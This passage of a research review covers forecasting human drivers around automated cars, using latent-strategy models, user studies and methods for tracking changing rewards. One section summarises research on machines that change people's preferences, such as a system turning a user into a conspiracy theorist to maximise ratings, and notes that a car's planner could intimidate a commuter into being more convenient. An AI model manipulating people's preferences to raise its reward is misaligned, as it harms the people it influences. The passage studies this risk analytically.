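The retaliating car shows another weakness of forecasting each episode separately. In the simplified game that Cooper and colleagues used to compute the car's strategy, crossing first pays 12 cents and crossing second pays 10. Forcing the car back therefore gains two cents now and costs at least eight in the next round. Suppose a forecaster knew the person's exact reward and knew that the car would back off, but treated each round as a separate game. He would predict that she forces the car back every time. Fourteen of the 31 stopped after doing it once. One participant explained that the gain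 was "quickly lost in the next round". A person's response rule includes how far ahead she plans, both within and across episodes.

The car that retaliated also sounded its horn, and Cooper and colleagues did not test the horn separately. They judged from the survey answers that the blocking mattered more than the horn.

### Models in which the strategy changes

If drivers respond differently as they gain experience, a forecaster can try to model the change. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, summarise how the other party is currently playing by a latent strategy, z. Their main example is an automated car and a human driver with similar commutes who meet every day. The driver may follow the car on some days and avoid it on others. Her strategy stays constant within an episode and changes afterwards:

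zₙ₊₁ is drawn from f(zₙ, τₙ)

where τₙ is the record of what happened in episode n. The rule f is the same every day.

When a driver adapts to the automated car, the forecast of her behaviour depends partly on the car's own past conduct. Suppose a wary driver passes at the merge with probability 0.27 and a bold one with probability 0.73. After a morning when the car hangs back, a wary driver becomes bold with probability 0.3. After a morning when it presses on, a bold driver becomes wary with the same probability. The commuter is wary on Monday. If the car hangs back on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the probability that she is bold on Thursday is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, and the forecast probability that she passes is 0.57. If the car presses on all three days, the forecast stays at 0.27.

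Xie and colleagues learn the strategies without anyone labelling them:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, takes the car's record of one episode and turns it into a few numbers, the predicted z for the next episode.
2. A decoder takes those numbers and tries to reproduce what the car experienced in the next episode, meaning how the situation developed and what reward the car received, given the car's actions.
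3. Training adjusts both networks on pairs of successive episodes, so that z comes to contain whatever in one episode helps to predict the next.
4. Meanwhile, the car learns by reinforcement how to act for each z. It maximises its reward over many episodes, which gives it a reason to steer the other party towards convenient strategies.

Xie and colleagues use the car's reward and never estimate the other party's, so they avoid the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. But they also lose the main benefit of estimating a reward, which is that it can transfer to new situations. A z learned at the commuter's ramp describes how she merges there, but the method doesn't predict what she would do at a junction. The tests used four simulated tasks and a game of air hockey between two robot arms, so they don't show how well the method predicts people.

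A fixed rule f is a strong assumption, because two people can react to the same episode in opposite ways. If the car hangs back and two drivers each pass it, one may feel encouraged and pass again the next day, while the other may yield because they believe in taking turns. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) gives the encoder the last several episodes instead of only one, so that it can infer which of several update rules the partner is following. For a new partner, the robot keeps its learned behaviours and retrains only the encoder and decoder.

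Retraining everything can take thousands of interactions, and the commuter, who merges once per working day, would need about four years to complete one thousand. In a study with human participants, the robot learned how to lead people to build a particular tower of blocks in fewer than 35 interactions. The commuter would complete 35 merges in about seven weeks, which would be enough if merging were as easy to learn as the tower task.

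Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, extended the tests with people to a game of tag. They stress that one person can also switch rules, for example from cooperating with the robot to competing against it. In the robot's model, these switches are random because the model doesn't connect them to the robot's actions.

The 2025 framework of Sagheb and colleagues makes that connection. It adds a second hidden variable, φ, which stands for the rule by which the person updates her strategy:

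human's action = π(s, z)

next z = g_short(s, car's action, human's action, z, φ)

next φ = g_long(s, car's action, human's action, φ)

For example, a driver's initial φ may lead her to drive defensively after the car merges in front of her. If the car does this too often, φ may change so that she responds aggressively to the same manoeuvre. The car can observe positions and actions but not z or φ, so it keeps a probability distribution over both and uses it to plan. Sagheb and colleagues show that the earlier models are special cases. Holding φ constant gives a latent strategy with a fixed update rule. Removing φ and setting z equal to the car's plan gives the best-response model.

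The first test of the framework used simulated drivers who normally respond to the car but start to take the lead once it has merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, they go back to responding. Over 100 encounters, a car using the framework slowed these drivers more than a best-response car did and had fewer collisions. The test favoured the framework, because the two values of φ in the car's model corresponded to the drivers' two modes.

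Even this framework assumes that g_long, the rule that changes the rule for the driver's response, stays constant, rather than the response itself. Estimating a rule at that level takes much more data. The commuter's strategy might change every few mornings, so a few months could reveal how she updates it. If the update rule itself changes twice a year, an observer would need years of merges to learn what causes those changes.

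### Whether modelling adaptation works with people

Sagheb and colleagues then ran a driving study with 20 people in two settings, a highway and a junction. Each person met each of three versions of the automated car 30 times per setting, for a total of 180 encounters per person. One version used the best-response model, another used the same model with random noise added to the car's actions, and the third used the new framework. As before, the car's goal in all three versions was to hold the person back without a collision.

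In both settings, people made less progress against the car with the new framework than against either of the others. That car also had fewer collisions at the junction, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy one. Participants rated it the hardest of the three to predict and said they changed their driving more in response to it.

These results support the idea that people adapt, but they are weaker evidence of accurate prediction than they appear. The outcome measured was how much the car held people back, and a car can hold people back without predicting their behaviour accurately. The statistical tests compare the three cars across all encounters, not early encounters with late ones, so the evidence that the new car kept its influence is mainly plotted averages and example trajectories. The tests also treat hundreds of encounters by the same 20 people as independent observations,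 which overstates the certainty of the results.

The new car, which blocked people unpredictably, held them back more. This fits better with the view that people in the first experiment passed more often because they could anticipate the car than with the view that they had simply grown tired of being blocked. If they had, unpredictable blocking should have annoyed them at least as much, and they should have pushed past the new car too. However, the new car may also have been better at blocking.

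An experiment with a drone gives less support. Eleven people repeatedly crossed a room while the drone crossed their path. When the drone always gave way at the same distance, it spent more time backing off in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, as it would if people had learned to insist on going first. But the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### When the car changes what she wants

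So far the driver's reward has stayed fixed, at least on the favoured reading. Carroll and colleagues study machines that change a person's reward. They compare how the reward changes under the machine's policy with its *natural reward evolution*, which is how it would have changed if the machine had done nothing. If the two differ, the machine has influenced the reward.

This definition is harder to apply to a car than to a chatbot. Silence can serve as the baseline for a chatbot, but a car that does nothing on a slip road obstructs other drivers. A researcher would have to choose another baseline for the car, such as the same traffic with a human driver in its place.

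In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a machine can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a machine that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the long-run average reward after the switch is high enough compared with the best available without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence, because some kinds of influence increase reward immediately.

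"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight candidates for the reward a machine should serve, including the person's initial reward, their reward at each moment and their final reward. Every candidate either encourages the machine to influence the person in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be of much use. Choosing a reward is easier when forecasting behaviour, because people act on the reward they have at the time.

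Suppose that before the commuter first met the automated car, she valued passing 1 less than yielding. A new job has since raised the value she places on passing by 0.5, and would have done so even if she had never met the car. The car has also blocked her repeatedly, and she has come to enjoy getting ahead of it, which adds another 2.

| Reward used for the forecast | Passing minus yielding | Chance that she passes |
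|---|---|---|
| The one she had at the start | −1 | 0.27 |
| The one she would have now without the car | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| The one she has now | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Only the last row predicts how the driver will merge tomorrow. The middle row is still useful, because comparing it with the last row shows how the car affects her behaviour. What she would want on reflection, or will think afterwards, can matter a great deal for how the car ought to treat her, but it doesn't predict the merge, because she will still race for the gap even if she regrets it later.

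For a merge a month away, the forecaster has to average over the rewards she might have by then:

P(pass) = sum over θ of P(θ by then | her record, the car's conduct until then) × P(pass | θ)

where each θ is a possible reward function. The first probability depends on how the car drives during the month, so the forecast has no definite value until someone specifies that. And if the car's planner uses such forecasts to maximise its own reward over many episodes, it has the incentive that the theorem describes. It could find that a month of giving way, or a month of intimidation, makes the commuter more convenient to merge with.

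The experiments with simulated cars don't show that a car has changed anyone's preferences about driving. They only leave it open.

### Robotaxis on public roads

The participants in these experiments met the car repeatedly in one sitting and risked only a bad score or a few cents. The commuter would probably learn more slowly, because she meets it once a day among hundreds of other cars, may not recognise it, and risks a real crash if she guesses wrong. But she can also learn from other people, as drivers did in the experiments with briefings that Mohammad and colleagues review, so she might change how she drives before she first meets the car.

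To measure adaptation on the road, researchers would have to follow the same drivers, or at least watch the same streets, as people get used to robotaxis. Rahmani and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that datasets recording such interactions over time "currently do not exist at scale". They add that few models of mixed traffic represent humans and automated cars adapting to each other.

The field's vocabulary can make this gap easy to miss. In their earlier study of junctions, Rahmani and colleagues define "behavioral adaptation" as the difference between how people drive around automated cars and how they drive around other people. By this definition, researchers can find adaptation in a single afternoon, with drivers who have never seen an automated car before.

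The shorter gaps that drivers accept in front of Waymo cars are a difference of this kind. Alhuraish and colleagues compared types of car in 9.1-second scenes, but did not compare dates. Drivers may have learned what to expect from Waymo cars, but the recordings would look the same if drivers had treated the cars this way from the first day.

Even a real trend would be hard to interpret, because the cars have changed too. According to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), Waymo confirmed that its engineers had been trying out less timid driving, and an engineering professor who rode in the cars saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". If San Francisco drivers now cut in less often than they did two years ago, they may have changed their opinion of how the same car behaves, or they may be responding to a more assertive car as they always would have.

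*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) points out that recordings of automated cars at different speeds often come from different surroundings, so apparent effects of automation are partly effects of location. Similarly, if a fleet expanded from city streets to motorways, the change in surroundings could produce an apparent trend.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) describes laughing cyclists in Golden Gate Park who held up a Waymo car by weaving in front of it, and reports that residents "have also learned" that such cars can be manipulated. The cyclists evidently expected the car to stay behind them. But the story is about a prank by cyclists, and it includes no measurements of how they or anyone else behaved when the cars were new.

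A convincing study would start recording a group of drivers before robotaxis arrived in their city and continue for a year or two afterwards. It would compare how the drivers treated robotaxis with how they treated human drivers in the same weeks, to control for general changes in their driving. It would also need the date of every software update, so that the researchers could tell whether a driver had changed or was responding to a change in how the robotaxis drove.

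## Detecting and following change between episodes

Forecasters will rarely know the date of every software update, and are even less likely to know when a driver changed jobs or had a near miss. They can still learn from her past mornings without assuming that she stayed the same throughout. They usually do this by giving recent mornings more weight than older ones, but it is hard to decide how much more.

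### A driver who may have switched

In the merge calculation, the commuter was either patient, passing on 27% of dry mornings, or hurried, passing on 73%. The arithmetic is easier in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that she is hurried to the probability that she is patient. Each pass adds 1 to the log odds, and each yield subtracts 1. If she starts from even odds and passes six times, the log odds reach +6, or about 400 to 1. It then takes six yields to bring them back to zero and a seventh to make "patient" more probable.

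A longer record makes the belief even slower to change. Over 100 mornings, a hurried driver raises the log odds by 46 on average. If she then becomes patient, the log odds fall at the same average rate, so an observer who weights every morning equally needs roughly another 100 mornings to notice.

Suppose instead that the observer allows a chance H that she switches type before each merge. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the exact rule for updating such a belief. If the log odds were L after yesterday's merge, then before today's merge they are

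L′ = log[((1 − H) · exp(L) + H) / (H · exp(L) + 1 − H)]

and today's pass or yield adds or subtracts 1 as before. If H is zero, L′ equals L and the observer forgets nothing. When L is near zero, L′ is about (1 − 2H) · L, so the belief weakens a little overnight. When L is large, L′ approaches log[(1 − H)/H], which is 2.94 for an H of 5%. Even an observer who was certain that she was hurried yesterday can give odds of only 95 to 5 that she is hurried today.

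The table starts from six passes in a row and shows the log odds before the next merge and the predicted chance that she passes.

| Yields since the six passes | Log odds, full memory | Forecast, full memory | Log odds, 5% chance of switching | Forecast, 5% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.73 | 2.46 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.71 | −0.68 | 0.42 |
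| 5 | 1 | 0.61 | −1.97 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.39 | −2.40 | 0.31 |

With a 5% chance of switching, three yields are enough to reverse the belief. The change also affects forecasts for conditions in which nobody has seen her drive. All nine merges took place in the dry, but after the third yield the forecast for a wet morning is 0.25, compared with 0.48 under full memory.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) similarly gives a robot's belief about a person a small probability at each step of returning to its starting value. For the commuter, a 10% chance of starting afresh from even odds is the same as a 5% chance of switching, because half the fresh starts give her the type she already had.

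### The price of a short memory

Forgetting makes forecasts worse for a driver who has not changed. If the commuter stays hurried, the full-memory forecast settles at the correct value, 0.73. If the observer assumes a 5% chance of switching, the forecast never exceeds 0.70 and averages about 0.63, because every chance run of yields lowers it. A hurried driver who merges every working day will yield three times in a row about three or four times a year, and each time the observer will wrongly conclude that she has become patient. But if she does become patient, the observer comes to believe it after about three mornings on average, instead of a hundred with full memory.

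Other values of H strike a different balance. The table gives the position after a long run of passes.

| Assumed chance of switching | Upper limit on log odds | Yields in a row that reverse the belief | Highest forecast of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | One more than her lead in passes | 0.73 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.61 |

The trade-off is severe here because a single merge is weak evidence. Glaze and colleagues show that the trade-off eases as each observation becomes more informative. A forecaster who used the commuter's speed and gap as well as her decision could forget faster with less loss of accuracy.

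Choosing H from data is difficult. At 5%, she would change about a dozen times in a year of working days, and the observer would struggle to tell when any of those changes happened. People face the same problem. Glaze and colleagues showed 48 people a series of points on a screen and asked them to judge which of two sources had produced each one. The chance that the source switched varied between blocks of trials, from 5% to 95%, and participants weren't told what it was. Most adjusted to it, though imperfectly.

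If drivers judge automated cars in a similar way, the commuter's memory depends on how often the car's behaviour has changed. If the car had behaved consistently for years, she would be slower to notice that a software update had made it bolder than if it had changed every few weeks, so her response rule would also change later.

### Why the amount of change needs a limit

The switching driver has only two types and a known chance of moving between them. Without restrictions like these, a changing reward can fit any behaviour and predict nothing, just like a reward with separate values for each date.

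Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem exactly for a reward that can change at every step t of an episode. For a noisily rational person with policy πₜ, the rewards that fit are

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ · (expected νₜ₊₁(next state))

where ν can be any function of state and time that is zero at the end. A constant reward left one free number for each state. A changing reward leaves one for each state at each step, so a grid of 25 cells and an episode of 50 steps have 1,250 free numbers instead of 25.

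Each method for following a changing reward needs a limit on how often or how fast the reward changes. Different limits lead to different forecasts from the same record.

### Rewards that change suddenly

Shehab and colleagues choose the sequence of rewards with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards because the value of an action depends on the rewards that come after it:

1. Start at the last step and find the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain.
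2. Put a switch at the beginning of that stretch.
3. Treat the value of reaching that point as known, and find the longest constant stretch that leads up to it.
4. Repeat until the stretches cover the whole episode.

The algorithm finds where each stretch begins by repeatedly halving the range of possible starting steps. It tests each candidate by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. Each stretch reaches back as far as possible, so no other sequence can do better. The algorithm therefore gives an exact answer in reasonable time, which is unusual for problems of this kind.

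The algorithm was tested on a simulated five-by-five grid with ten reward functions, each of which switched at five random times during 50 steps. Given the exact policy, it found all five switches. It needed a great deal of data to do as well when it had to work from recorded behaviour.

| Recorded trajectories | Switches found, on average |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
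| 200,000 | 1.1 |

Even 200,000 trajectories provide an average of 8,000 observations per cell at each step. The algorithm misses switches when data are scarce because it allows for errors in the estimated policy, and a simpler sequence of rewards then fits within the margin of error. Missing real changes is better than inventing them if the aim is a simple explanation, but a forecaster who misses a recent change will keep predicting the old behaviour.

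In the simulation, every trajectory follows the same schedule, so observers can watch each switch millions of times. The commuter's changes happen between mornings, and each morning provides only one merge. A forecaster can partly make up for having so little data by using a few features instead of a separate number for every state and action. The comparison of one reward with two on her twenty recorded mornings is a small version of this approach that uses a single weight, and even it could miss a real change from patient to hurried.

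When the dates of changes are known, the record can be divided there. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, divide a record at given times and fit a separate reward to each part. They demonstrate this with a simulated snake that chases a target around a grid. Whenever the snake reaches the target, a new one appears somewhere else, so a single reward for the whole record would have to account for conflicting goals. For the commuter, a manufacturer could divide the record at each software update. This would catch changes that coincide with an update, including changes in her response to the car that have nothing to do with her reward, but it would miss changes at other times, such as those caused by a new job.

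Recent events can also influence a switch. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, model behaviour as a series of short stretches with different rewards, and let both the rewards and the policy depend on past decisions and surroundings. Their model performed better on simulated and animal data than models without history dependence. A driver whom the car blocked yesterday may be more likely to race for the gap today, which a fixed 5% chance of switching cannot represent. But modelling history adds quantities to estimate, and one merge a day provides little data for them.

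### Rewards that drift

A reward may also change gradually, for example as a driver gets used to a new road. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, developed a method for this and applied it to rodents moving through a maze. It assumes that the weights follow a random walk, in which each weight moves by a small random amount at every step. For one weight that changes between mornings, fitting this model means choosing w₁ to w_N to maximise

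log P(record | w₁, …, w_N) − [(w₂ − w₁)² + … + (w_N − w_{N−1})²] / 2σ²

where σ is the typical size of a step. A small σ makes the weights almost constant, and a large one lets them follow every pass and yield.

Squaring the changes penalises sudden ones heavily. If σ is 0.1, a jump from w = 1 to w = 2 in one morning carries a penalty of 50 units of log-likelihood, while ten steps of 0.1 carry a total penalty of only 5. A commuter who became hurried overnight would therefore seem to have changed over several weeks. Counting switches has the opposite effect, because a drift over ten mornings counts as ten switches. This method therefore tends to describe the drift as one or two jumps if those fit the data. Forecasters should probably allow jumps if they expect software updates to cause most changes, and drift if they expect practice to cause them.

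Shehab and colleagues compared the random-walk method with their own method, which assumes a small number of unknown features. They learned changing rewards on an open grid and used them to predict behaviour on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that were hard to leave. The table shows the log-likelihood of behaviour under each policy; values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
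|---|---|---|
| From the true changing reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| From a changing reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| From random-walk weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From one constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

On the grid with barriers, copying the old policy gave better predictions than using random-walk or constant rewards. Letting a reward change does not guarantee that it will transfer, even when the true weights follow a random walk, as they did in this test. Both reward methods assigned rewards only to states and not to actions, which may have affected the comparison.

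*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that covers both kinds of change. The researchers found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial, and that the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed gradually. In both cases, the models predicted actions held out of the fitting, which is good evidence that changing rewards can describe real behaviour. Forecasting is generally harder, though, because a forecaster has no later behaviour to show which way the reward was moving.

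### Updating after every episode

The random-walk method fits a whole record at once. For a car that meets the commuter every morning, it would be convenient to correct the previous estimate and then discard the data. The simplest rule adapts the maximum-entropy update:

new w = old w + μ · (observed saving − expected saving)

The saving is the time she gains by passing, and μ is the step size. If μ shrinks as the record grows, the estimate settles and eventually stops responding to new mornings. If μ stays constant, recent mornings always count for more than earlier ones.

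For a driver with w near 1.5, a step size of 0.1 gives the estimate a memory of about ten mornings and a standard deviation of 0.23 around the true value. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 but extends the memory to about a hundred mornings. Patient and hurried drivers differ by 1 in w, so the estimate with the larger step is accurate enough to tell them apart most of the time, and it follows a change ten times as fast.

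Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses a more elaborate algorithm with a constant step size. The algorithm observes other algorithms as they search for the setting θ with the highest reward R(θ), each repeatedly moving θ in the direction that seems to raise R. It estimates the slope of R from these moves. It then takes its own noisy steps up the estimated slope, giving more weight to slopes measured close to its current position. In the long run, it visits each setting with a frequency proportional to exp(β · R(θ)), so the logarithm of the frequencies gives the shape of R.

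Krishnamurthy then lets the reward jump between a finite number of reward functions, with probabilities that the observer doesn't know. The result depends on how fast the jumps are compared with the observer's steps. If the jumps are much rarer, the observer can treat the reward as practically constant. If they happen at a similar rate, the observer's estimate follows a process that switches along with the reward. If they are much more frequent, the observer learns only the average of the reward functions, weighted by how often each occurs.

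The last case can also arise when forecasting the commuter. If she is running late on some mornings and not on others, an estimate that updates slowly will describe a driver halfway between the two, just as pooling patient and hurried drivers did. Discounting older mornings faster won't help much if whether she is late one day is independent of whether she was late the day before.

Krishnamurthy's theorem applies to learning algorithms whose gradients can be observed, with noise, at every step, but a driver's choice to pass reveals much less. The theorem also concerns the limit of very small steps, so it doesn't show how well the method would work after thirty merges.

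Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the step size automatically. Their method learns a cost function, represented by a neural network with parameters θ, and updates it after each demonstration:

1. Observe one trajectory from the expert and generate one from the current policy.
2. Calculate how a small change in θ would alter the cost of each trajectory.
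3. Change θ so as to lower the cost of the expert's trajectory compared with the generated one. A matrix P sets the size of the change.
4. Update P using the curvature of the two costs and a fixed matrix Q, then improve the policy under the new cost function.

The matrix Q stops P from shrinking to zero. For the commuter's single weight, if each merge adds about one unit of curvature to the log-likelihood, the step size without Q falls to about 0.01 by the hundredth morning. With a Q of 0.01, it never falls below about 0.095. The same calculation gives the best step size for tracking a weight that drifts by about 0.1 each morning. Ghanem and colleagues describe θ as a single fixed unknown and include Q to keep the estimate responsive, but in this simple case Q has the same effect as assuming that θ drifts.

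They tested the method on simulated control tasks and a radar scenario. In the control tasks, they scored each method by the average reward its policy earned over all episodes, scaled so that the expert scores 1. On a task where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, their method scored 0.68 and the best alternative scored 0.25. On a task with a hopping robot, the scores were almost equal, at 0.803 and 0.799. The expert's reward stayed the same throughout these tasks, so the results show that the method learns quickly but don't test whether it can follow a change.

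### Lowering confidence instead of changing the reward

A forecaster may notice that something has changed without having enough data to estimate a new reward. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead keep the old reward and change β, the consistency factor in the noisily rational model. They interpret a low β as a sign that the model describes the person badly, whether or not she is behaving irrationally. The robot updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule after each of her actions.

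If the person does what the reward predicts, high values of β become more probable and the forecast narrows. If she departs from it, the opposite happens. Between updates, the robot slightly evens out the probabilities of the about ten values of β it considers, so that old observations gradually lose influence. Estimating one number is fast enough to do while the person is moving.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. The quadcopter's model assumed that people walk straight to a known goal. In one set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. With an adjustable β, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance, while versions with a fixed high or low β came closer to the person. The adjustable version also reached its goal sooner. In another set, people walked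 to two goals that the model included and then to one that it did not. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

This approach widens the forecast without explaining why the person departed from it. The robot never learned that there was coffee on the floor. In the merge, suppose the forecaster assumes that the commuter is hurried and gives 95% probability to β = 1 and 5% to β = 0, which would make her choices random. The predicted probability that she passes starts at 0.72, falls to 0.61 after five yields in a row, and only approaches 0.50 if she keeps yielding. If she has become patient, the correct probability is 0.27, which no β between 0 and 1 can produce while the reward still favours passing.

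An uncertain forecast can still be useful because it gives the car a reason to leave more room. Fisac and colleagues also suggest re-estimating the reward when confidence falls. If only a few rewards are possible, such as those of distracted, cautious and aggressive drivers, the robot can keep a joint belief about the reward and β. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) lets both the person's goal and β change over time, much as the commuter's type could change between mornings.

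### Tests on human driving

Researchers have tried very little of this on drivers. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, testing a confidence belief on recorded motorway traffic. The system predicts a nearby vehicle's acceleration and calculates the probability of a collision. It narrows its forecast to a small area when its recent predictions have been accurate and widens it when the vehicle moves unexpectedly. But the predictions come from a neural network rather than an inferred reward, and the belief follows changes within one encounter, not between episodes.

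| Method | Restriction on change | Data used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues | Fewest switches, or few features | Simulated grids |
| Zhu and colleagues | Changes only at known times | Simulated grid |
| Ke and colleagues | Switches between a set of rewards, depending on history | Simulations and animals |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Small random steps | Simulated grid and rodents |
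| Jha and colleagues | Switches or gradual change | Mice |
| Krishnamurthy | Jumps between a finite number of rewards | Learning algorithms |
| Ghanem and colleagues | Penalty on large updates | Simulated control tasks and radar |
| Fisac and colleagues | Fixed reward, gradual change in β | People walking |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | No reward, changing confidence in a neural predictor | Recorded and simulated motorway traffic |

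None of these tests follows a driver's reward from one day to the next. Sagheb and colleagues came closer by recording repeated simulator encounters, but their framework tracked the drivers' strategies instead of their rewards. Records like these would suit a first test, in which researchers could set the assumed rate of change using some of the drivers, then check on the others whether forecasts that allow for change are more accurate than full-memory forecasts.
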